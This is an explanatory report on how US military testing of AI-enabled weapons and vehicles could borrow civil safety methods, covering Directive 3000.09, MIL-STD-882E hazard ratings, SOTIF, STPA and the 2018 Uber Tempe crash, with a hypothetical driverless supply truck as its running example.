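# What military AI testing can learn from civil safety engineering

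## Military testing of AI and the civil safety practices it could borrow

Test and evaluation means trying out a military system and judging from the results whether it does what its users need. Armed forces have tested radios, aircraft and missiles this way for most of a century. They now also have to test systems that contain machine learning, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video or a munition that finds its own target. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices face much the same task, since their products can kill people when they go wrong. Over several decades, these civil industries and their regulators have developed methods for deciding when a product is safe enough to use and for learning from it afterwards. Since 2020, several experts have urged the US Department of Defense to borrow from these methods.

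The Department of Defense has had a second name, the Department of War, since September 2025, although formally changing its name would take an act of Congress. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change followed an order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". The new label does not change any existing regulations.

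### Testing and the decision to field

The US military divides testing into two parts. Developmental testing takes place during design, when the programme and its contractor look for faults and fix them. In operational testing, real users operate the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to judge whether it works there. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes this division for aircraft. Developmental testers concentrate on whether the aircraft is safe to fly and meets the contract's specifications, while operational testers concentrate on tactics and whether a crew can carry out its mission.

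The Air Force has traditionally run developmental testing first and operational testing second. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both goes to an ordinary unit, and the service declares an "initial operating capability" once that unit can use it effectively. Full capability often comes several years later.

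Senior acquisition officials, not the testers, decide whether to field a system, weighing the test results against cost, schedule and military need. For the largest programmes, federal law bars full-rate production until operational testing is complete and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The director's office (the "operational test office"), which the Department of Defense cut sharply in 2025, oversees this testing independently of the programmes. It approves test plans and reports the results, but it has no veto. In December 2024 it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which contains its procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

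### What Directive 3000.09 asks of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a further check for some autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Semi-autonomous weapons, which include many guided missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, and the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon.

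Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
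- the programme has a plan for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, and for this one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. For this approval, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. The programme must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service.

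The senior review has broad exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons and for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacking equipment under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though the department must now notify Congress of any waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, so for more than six years outsiders had no track record by which to judge the process.

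The duty to test is broader than the requirement for senior review, because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons and applies however the department buys them. It continues after the first operational test. When a programme changes the software, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, they must test how it behaves in that state. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

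Much military AI falls outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything else that is not a weapon system. That wording probably also excludes software that combines sensor feeds and proposes targets for people to approve. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

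The directive may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary raising concerns about any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

### Safety and effectiveness

This policy merges two judgements, one about safety and one about effectiveness. Safety, in engineering, means freedom from unintended harm, while effectiveness means that the system accomplishes its mission. Since a weapon harms people when it works as intended, a safety engineer looks at unintended harm, such as a strike on the wrong target or a drone crashing among friendly troops.

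Safety and effectiveness can conflict. For example, a ship's gun might fire at incoming drones whenever a recognition model is confident enough that they are hostile. If engineers raise the required confidence, the gun will fire at fewer friendly aircraft, but it will also let more attackers through, and the crew may die as a result. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off openly. In the directive's glossary, it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The glossary also lists enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. Military testers therefore have to measure safety and effectiveness together and account for an opponent, so a civil method that deals only with accidental harm will cover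 only part of what they need to test.

### Why learned components strain the system

The traditional sequence of tests suits a machine whose engineers have written down what it should do and then stopped changing it. The sequence is poorly suited to learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

Developers of a model that finds tanks in aerial photographs cannot write out what a tank looks like in every light, season and state of camouflage. Instead, they collect photographs, label the tanks, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A tester can still set a target, such as finding 95 per cent of the tanks in a fresh set of photographs, but there is no full specification to check the model against and no line of code that contains the rule for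 "tank". The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, calls this a "fundamental and persistent challenge". Testers have to work out what requirements to test a model against, first on its own and then again as part of a larger system.

The model's behaviour also depends on which photographs the developers happened to collect. The committee pointed out that most current models do not learn in the field and that a neural network's calculations are themselves predictable. The difficulty comes from sensor noise, missing data, faulty equipment and unfamiliar weather, which affect the model's inputs in operation. Theorists do not yet understand well how models respond to such inputs, and the failures are often abrupt and hard to anticipate. The committee was certain that fielded models will meet conditions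 absent from their training data. A high score in one desert is therefore decent evidence of performance in similar deserts but much weaker evidence of performance in a city in winter. An enemy can also corrupt the data that developers use for retraining.

Retraining is the usual remedy for unfamiliar conditions, but each update can significantly change a system's performance. A version that recognises a new vehicle may do worse on an old one, so evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. A process that ends testing once the system is fully in service is therefore poorly suited to a component that keeps changing while in use.

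The National Academies committee concluded that test processes that had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years fail when applied to AI. It also found that the service had no standard, repeatable way to integrate, test and sustain AI. The few examples it knew of, such as the video-analysis effort Project Maven, involved software that the Air Force had added to systems already in the field, outside the normal acquisition process. These findings date from 2023, before the operational test office published its AI manual. Written procedures have improved since then, but staffing may not have. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

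### How three civil sectors decide

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before any airline may carry passengers in it. In the United States, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration first agree which rules apply. The manufacturer then shows, through analysis, laboratory work and flight tests, that the design complies with each rule, and the agency issues a type certificate. The worse the consequences if a part fails, the more evidence the manufacturer has to supply. Later design changes also need approval.

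US car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks afterwards, by testing cars it buys and investigating crashes and complaints. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, which for a software fault may mean an over-the-air update. Self-certification lets new technology onto the road quickly, but some of its faults are found only once the cars are in use. European regulators, by contrast, approve each type of vehicle before sale.

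The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must get clearance by showing that the device is about as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical evidence. Makers of devices with learned components want to retrain them after sale. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

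In the Pentagon's senior review, as in aviation and medicine, officials must approve the weapon before anyone uses it, but these officials work for the department that wants the weapon. Medicine is the closest match in another respect, because the FDA must judge whether a device is both safe and effective, while aviation regulators are not much concerned with whether an airliner is profitable.

### Proposals to borrow from industry

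In October 2020, the consultancy WestExec Advisors published *Building Trust Through Testing*, an early case for borrowing civil safety practices. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, wrote the report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. They asked for a body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate AI testing, joint research with industry and academia, and a framework for matching the testing of machine learning to the risk involved. At a discussion of the report hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chefitz urged the department to look at private-sector practice, including simulation and the standards for safety-critical systems. She also urged it to learn from accidents with commercial self-driving vehicles so that the military could avoid similar ones.

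The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force appoint one general or senior civilian as its AI testing "champion", with the authority to change practice across the service and the job of bringing in the best methods from companies, universities and other government testers. One of its examples came from self-driving cars. Some developers have their cars record the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, retrain the model on those recordings, and simulate events too rare to record on the road. The committee did not think the Air Force could simply buy such a system. It knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the service's needs, and many commercial tools depend on a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which forward units are unlikely to have in a war.

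*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes more detailed recommendations. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". The department should give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. Programme offices should keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, as AI companies do, because a model's technical score may not reflect how useful it is in the field. The paper also recommends that the department rethink its safety rules for tests, since a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger a pilot. This last change would speed up testing rather than add caution.

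These proposals use "industry" to mean two different things. The National Academies and CNAS draw mainly on software companies, which release often, watch how people use their products and correct mistakes quickly. The standards for safety-critical systems that Chefitz mentioned come from industries in which a company must produce evidence of safety before release. A military programme can use both approaches, but they conflict whenever an update is ready and nobody has yet shown that it is safe, and advice to "adopt best practice" does not resolve that conflict.

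Later proposals divide along similar lines. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) called for benchmarks specific to each mission, attempts to trick the system into breaking the law of war, and testing throughout the system's life. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations and so has a stake in such proposals. A white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), came closer to traditional safety engineering. The experts wanted developers to identify and remedy hazards before moving a system to a new setting. They also wanted governments to consider standards for investigating serious incidents and to coordinate military testing with civilian standards.

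Ideas have also moved from the military to industry. In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, offered military flight testing as a model for AI companies. O'Connor described how testers start in the middle of an aircraft's "envelope", the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres it was designed for. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Testers then move outwards step by step, and their results set the limits for ordinary pilots. O'Connor conceded that an AI system's envelope has many more dimensions and may shift as the system learns, and that the system may behave badly even well inside it.

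Several of the safety methods that the Pentagon could now borrow from civil engineers began in the US military. In 1949 the military set out a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. Car makers and medical device companies now use it routinely. System safety, the practice of looking for hazards across a whole system from the start of design, grew largely out of the Air Force's early ballistic missile programmes. The Pentagon published its general standard for the field, MIL-STD-882, in 1969, and Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous weapons to follow a later edition, 882E.

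## Finding hazards before testing begins

Testers cannot plan a useful test until someone has listed what could go wrong. Safety engineers call making this list hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in certain surroundings. For example, a truck may be moving too fast to stop for a person on the road ahead. The list matters especially for learned components, because testers have no full specification to check them against and tend to find only the faults they look for.

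An imaginary army truck, unarmed and driverless, carries ammunition, food and water along 30 kilometres of road from a depot to units near a front line. A machine-learning component, the "recogniser", picks out people, vehicles and obstacles using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Ordinary software uses the recogniser's output to steer and brake. One operator at the depot supervises four trucks by radio and can stop or steer any of them. Soldiers and local civilians use the same road, and the enemy can jam the radio and watch the road with drones.

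### The US military's standard method

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, the programme office and its contractor begin by listing hazards. To find them, they study the system's design, how people will operate it, its intended use and surroundings, and records of mishaps with similar systems, meaning unintended events that caused death, injury or damage. They enter each hazard in a tracking system, which the programme maintains for the rest of the system's life.

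The team then rates how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. In the 2012 text, a "catastrophic" mishap is one that could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. "Critical" starts at a permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of $1 million. "Marginal" starts at an injury that costs a day's work or a loss of $100,000, and anything smaller is "negligible". Probability runs from "frequent", meaning likely to occur often in the life of one item, down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Together the two ratings give a level of risk:

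| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard then ranks the ways to reduce the risks. The best is to remove the hazard through design, for instance by sending the truck along a road where nobody walks. Next come changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe (a lower top speed), safety devices (an independent emergency brake), warnings (a horn), and finally signs, training and procedures, such as telling soldiers to keep off the road. Programmes should avoid relying on this last group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Before the system can endanger anyone, an official with the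 right authority must accept the remaining risk. If that risk is high or serious, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

### Why software gets a different treatment

The matrix needs a probability, and software rarely has a credible one. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in the standard, which describes working out the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best". Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware:

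- *Autonomous* software controls the hardware with no chance for a person or another system to step in safely.
- *Semi-autonomous* software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to step in.
- *Redundant fault tolerant* software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, and has independent backups for each hazard.
- *Influential* software supplies information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
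- *No safety impact* covers everything else.

The control category and the severity of the possible mishap determine how much checking the software needs. For the most critical software, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At the next level down, it can leave out the code analysis, and at the third level the design analysis as well. At the fourth, it needs only safety tests. A programme that skips the required work on the most critical software must record a high risk. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) gives detailed instructions for these tasks.

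The truck's contractor could describe its driving software as semi-autonomous while the radio works. Once the enemy jams the radio, the operator cannot step in and the software is autonomous. Both categories call for the fullest checks when a mishap could kill, so the truck gets the same checks either way. The category would matter more for software that suggests targets to a human. If the contractor persuades the programme that such software is merely influential, engineers can skip the design and code analysis even though a mistake could be fatal. That rating depends on the assumption that operators really do check the suggestions.

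These checks suit ordinary code better than learned components. An engineer cannot find out how the recogniser distinguishes a person from a bush by reading its code. Analysing the requirements and architecture is still worthwhile because it shows what the rest of the truck does with the recogniser's output, but most evidence about the recogniser itself has to come from its data and from tests.

The recogniser's failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs it handles badly, so testers cannot simply measure the rate and put it into the matrix. They could for a brake valve, because engineers can run hundreds of identical valves until some wear out. Software does not wear out, and every copy makes the same mistake when it gets the same input.

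Suppose the recogniser misses 1 per cent of people in clear daylight and 20 per cent at dusk in rain. If 2 per cent of its encounters with people happen at dusk in rain and the rest in clear daylight, it misses about 1.4 per cent of people overall (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20). Then enemy drones force the army to run its trucks in worse weather and light, and half of the encounters happen at dusk in rain. The recogniser now misses 10.5 per cent of people (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20), more than seven times the earlier rate, even though nobody has changed the truck. Engineers also cannot treat ten camera frames as ten independent chances to see someone, because whatever hides a person in one frame will usually hide them in the next.

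With enough trials, testers can estimate a failure rate for stated conditions, but they cannot apply that rate to a war in which the enemy helps choose the conditions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that the problem goes deeper, because classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and this is infeasible for machine learning. It proposes putting less trust in the learned component and guarding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify.

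### A standard still waiting for its AI chapter

The Pentagon has known for years that its safety standard, 882E, needs revision. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, told a defence industry conference that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Air Force had drafted a successor, 882F, in January 2021. According to its cover letter, the existing guidance was "woefully lacking" on these topics, and software safety analysis had long assumed that software was deterministic. The draft included an unfinished AI version of the criticality ratings.

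Progress since then has been slow. In 2021 the department set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard, replace it with a civil one or combine the two. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard. The department issued a limited change in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm, but had not approved 882F as of October 2024. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page, which now carries the "Department of War" name, still lists 882E as the standard.

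Meanwhile, the US military services have improvised their own guidance. The Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) gives aircraft programmes guidance on adapting their airworthiness criteria when AI supports a safety-critical function. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes similar work at the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. For the Navy, Bruce Nagy drew up fourteen tasks for checking AI functions, from requirements to testing. According to Green, developers choose tasks based on how much confidence they need, and each task comes with questions about the function's safety and reliability. This guidance is useful, but a contractor that works for all three services may have to follow a different set for each.

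*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the military standard offers little detail on which safety measures suit which level of risk. It proposes borrowing them from ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics and software. A different car standard is more relevant to learned components.

### Harm when nothing has broken

Car makers use separate standards for two safety questions. ISO 26262, as the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs sums it up, covers whether engineers have correctly built the function they specified. ISO 21448 covers whether the specified function is safe enough in the first place, which the industry calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. This includes hazards that arise when every part works, for example because glare from a low sun obscures a camera's view or because the designers did not foresee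 how people would behave.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows why the distinction matters. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before it first labelled her a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

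Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began.

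After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the woman without exceeding the braking limit Uber had set. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

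The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The perception software repeatedly got the label wrong, but no part had broken, and the software responded to its own changing labels as its designers had specified. Engineers who asked only what happens when the lidar fails could have studied this car for months without finding the problem.

Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and this had not exposed the hazard either. Yet it was an ordinary hazard: the central reservation had brickwork that looked like a footpath, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it could anticipate from the system's limitations.

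### The four areas of SOTIF

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the scenarios are hazardous. This gives four areas, shown here with examples for the supply truck:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An oncoming truck on a dry, straight road, which testers have tried many times | Low sun that blinds the cameras, which engineers have found but not yet fixed |
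| **Unknown** | An odd-looking trailer that nobody has thought of, which the truck would handle well | A new camouflage net that makes soldiers look like bushes, which nobody has thought of |

Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For each known hazard, they look for the design weakness and the conditions that trigger it. They can then improve the sensor or software, or narrow the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system may run. For example, they might ban the truck from driving west at sunset. Testers then recreate the triggering conditions and check that the fix works. If it does, the scenario moves into the known, non-hazardous area.

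Testers look for unknown hazards by driving long distances in varied conditions, running simulations with randomly altered weather and traffic, and studying what goes wrong in service. Once they discover a hazardous scenario, engineers can start to fix it. Nobody can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain, so testers can only track how often new ones turn up and judge whether the rate has fallen far enough.

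This reasoning relies on the world changing slowly. A car maker that finds fewer surprises each month has some reason to think few remain. The army's truck faces an opponent who studies it and creates new surprises, perhaps by leaving dummies in the road or painting misleading markings. A falling rate of discovery may mean only that the enemy has not yet taken an interest in the truck. Military testers can still use the four areas, but they need people playing the enemy to search for unknown hazards and to repeat the search as the enemy's tactics change.

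The car industry has also begun to write rules specifically for AI. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. According to a briefing by Critical Systems Labs, the document says it cannot give detailed requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Defence officials will therefore not find a finished civil rulebook for learned components.

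### Looking for unsafe commands

The Tempe crash also involved a problem between two systems that each worked on its own. Uber's converted Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it during self-driving tests because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. According to the NTSB, the Volvo braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

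System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has also argued against using AI in nuclear command, developed it with colleagues. They treat safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when people or software give unsafe commands, often because they have a wrong picture of the situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) breaks the method into four steps.

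The analysts **define the losses**, which are the outcomes that people with a stake in the system cannot accept. For the truck, these include death or injury to soldiers or civilians, loss of the truck or its cargo, and supplies that arrive too late to be useful. STPA covers mission losses such as late supplies, which would not count as a mishap under 882E. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the truck being unable to stop before it reaches a person, or standing still where the enemy can see it.

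Analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. A commander gives the operator a route and a schedule, the operator sends commands to the driving software, and the driving software controls the brakes, steering and engine. Information about the road goes from the recogniser to the driving software and, by radio, to the operator. The diagram shows that the enemy can take away both the operator's view of the road and ability to stop the truck by jamming one radio link, because the operator sees the road only through the truck's cameras.

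**Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "brake", these are:

- *not giving it*: the software does not brake when a soldier steps into the road;
- *giving it*: the software stops the truck in the open, in view of enemy drones;
- *giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order*: the software brakes when the truck is already too close to stop;
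- *applying it for too long or too short a time*: the software releases the brakes while someone is still in front of the truck.

For each unsafe command, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why the software or operator might give it even with every part working. In one scenario, the recogniser keeps switching its label for a camouflaged soldier between "bush" and "person", and the driving software discards its record of the soldier's movement at each switch, as Uber's software did. In another, the enemy jams the truck's radio on an exposed bridge, and the truck stops there because it follows a rule to stop whenever it loses contact. In a third, the operator's screen freezes on a picture of an empty road, and the operator, busy with three other trucks, tells the truck to drive on while a civilian is standing in front of it.

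A failure-mode analysis of the radio would also have listed "loss of signal", but the analyst might well have written "truck stops" beside it and looked no further. In STPA, the analyst has to ask whether stopping in that place is itself dangerous.

Each scenario leads to a test requirement. The figures here are illustrative.

1. *The truck must stop for people whom the recogniser labels inconsistently.* At 40 km/h it covers 11 metres a second. With half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s² on wet gravel, it needs about 21 metres to stop. A one-second pause like Uber's would raise this to 32. Testers should have dummies in camouflage step out 25 metres ahead, and in some runs should deliberately switch the recogniser's label during the approach.
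2. *The truck must not stop in the open just because it has lost contact.* A team playing the enemy should choose where to jam the radio. The truck must continue to the nearest covered stopping place unless something blocks the road.
3. *The truck must not drive on because of an old picture.* The operator's screen must flag any picture more than two seconds old, and the truck must refuse a "drive on" command based on one. Testers should try this with an operator who is supervising four trucks, as in service.

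A contractor could pass the first test by making the truck brake for every shadow, but that truck could not make deliveries. Testers therefore also have to count false stops, using the same software version and settings as in the first test.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The main alternatives are failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from individual parts, and fault trees, which start from a mishap and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The advantage of fault trees is that engineers can calculate the probability of the mishap if they know how often each part fails. But a learned component has no reliable failure rate, so they can't reliably calculate that probability when the tree includes one.

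Independent comparisons are few and small. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied all three methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more of the software's safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision-avoidance system and reported similar results from both. Neither study shows how experienced analysts would do on a weapon or a military vehicle.

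The most relevant military evidence comes from a US Air Force flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, which the Department of Defense summarises in its guidebook. A team of experts applied STPA after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, the system meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate, some procedures for passing control between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a human might have been unsafe.

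This result is striking because the official process had already approved the aircraft. It is less clear how much STPA itself contributed. Any group of experts who took a fresh look at a new kind of aircraft would probably have found something, and no second team repeated the exercise with another method. John Thomas, one of the two people who wrote up the case, helped develop STPA. The number of issues is also weak evidence of how many accidents the changes prevented. Still, one would expect a review of individual parts to miss unclear handovers between human and software, and the analysis took little time. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) puts the work at about one to two weeks.

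### Cost and dependence on the analyst

Critics complain that STPA takes a lot of time and that its results depend on who does it. Two analysts may draw different diagrams of the same truck, and one who leaves out the radio link will miss everything that can go wrong with it. The Department of Defense agrees that the results depend on the analysts. It warns testers that quality may vary widely with the analysts' skill and the participation of experts on the system.

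Thomas and Young audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsors wanted. They scored the work against SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA, on a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of 70 items, 57 scored 0 and none scored 3. The team was talented and used the vocabulary of STPA, but it had no formal training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start.

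The auditors blame the execution, not the method. They may be right, but both have a professional interest in STPA, and if every failure is blamed on execution, no result can count against the method. For a programme manager, the practical lesson is probably that talented engineers can spend years on STPA and get little from it if nobody on the team knows how to do it. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training and an experienced facilitator for a first project. That is a small commitment for one aircraft programme, but there could be too few facilitators if hundreds of programmes want them at once.

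### STPA in US defence

STPA is now used outside academia. The Air Force flight test is one example, and Thomas lists experience with the Army, Navy and Space Force. Some government bodies now require STPA, and they can cite J3307 in contracts to specify what a supplier must deliver.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends STPA to developmental testers for planning tests of autonomous systems, particularly where humans and software share control or several autonomous systems work together. Programmes don't have to follow this advice. The department also acknowledges that STPA does not directly produce a severity or a probability. The truck's engineers could use it to find that a jammed radio might strand the truck on a bridge, but they would still have to rate the hazard's severity and probability on the 882E matrix before an official could accept the risk.

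## Choosing test conditions and deciding how much testing is enough

Hazard analysis gives testers a list of things to try, such as having a camouflaged dummy step out 25 metres in front of the supply truck. They still have to choose the light, weather, road surface and speed for each run, and decide how many clean runs would convince them that the truck is safe. Car makers have worked on both problems for more than a decade. Their methods for choosing conditions carry over fairly well to military vehicles, but their best evidence that driverless cars are safe doesn't, because it comes from hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving.

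### From operating domain to test runs

A car maker starts by writing down the operating domain, which the industry calls the "operational design domain". It can include limits on places, weather, times of day, and types of road and traffic, according to J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. For the supply truck, the domain might be gravel and paved roads between the depot and the forward units, at up to 40 km/h, by day or night, with at least 50 metres of visibility and no snow.

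A civil company can choose a domain that suits its product. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, built up its safety record in cities with little or no snow. An army can write "no snow" into the truck's domain too, but its soldiers will still need ammunition when it snows, and a commander may send the truck out anyway. Military testers therefore need some evidence about conditions just outside the domain as well as inside it.

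Engineers then break the domain into scenarios. A common scheme, which German car makers and researchers developed in the PEGASUS project, has three levels of detail. Engineers first describe the scenario in plain words, such as "a soldier steps into the road ahead of the truck". They then give each quantity a range, so that the soldier appears 15 to 60 metres ahead, the truck is travelling at 10 to 40 km/h, and the light varies from noon to full darkness. Finally, they pick exact values from those ranges, and each set of values is one test run.

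Developers of self-driving cars take test scenarios from hazard analysis, traffic rules, recordings of ordinary driving and crash records. Waymo's engineers, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

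The number of possible test runs grows quickly as conditions are added. Four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three road surfaces, five sorts of clothing and three speeds make 720 combinations for one soldier stepping into one road. The Department of Defense puts the number of conditions and scenarios that an autonomous system may meet at billions to trillions, once terrain, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions are included.

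Testers can't try every combination, so they use statistical designs to choose a sample. One design makes every pair of values, such as rain with gravel or dusk with camouflage, occur together at least once. For the truck's 720 combinations, that takes fewer than 30 runs. This is an efficient way to look for faults caused by one or two conditions, but it can miss a fault that needs three at once. One run per combination also gives almost no information about how often the truck fails.

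### Simulators, ranges and roads

Car companies run most scenarios in simulation, repeat a much smaller number on closed tracks, and then drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. Simulation is cheap and hurts nobody. Track tests use the real brakes, cameras and road surface. Road driving reveals situations that nobody thought of, and engineers can add these to the simulator.

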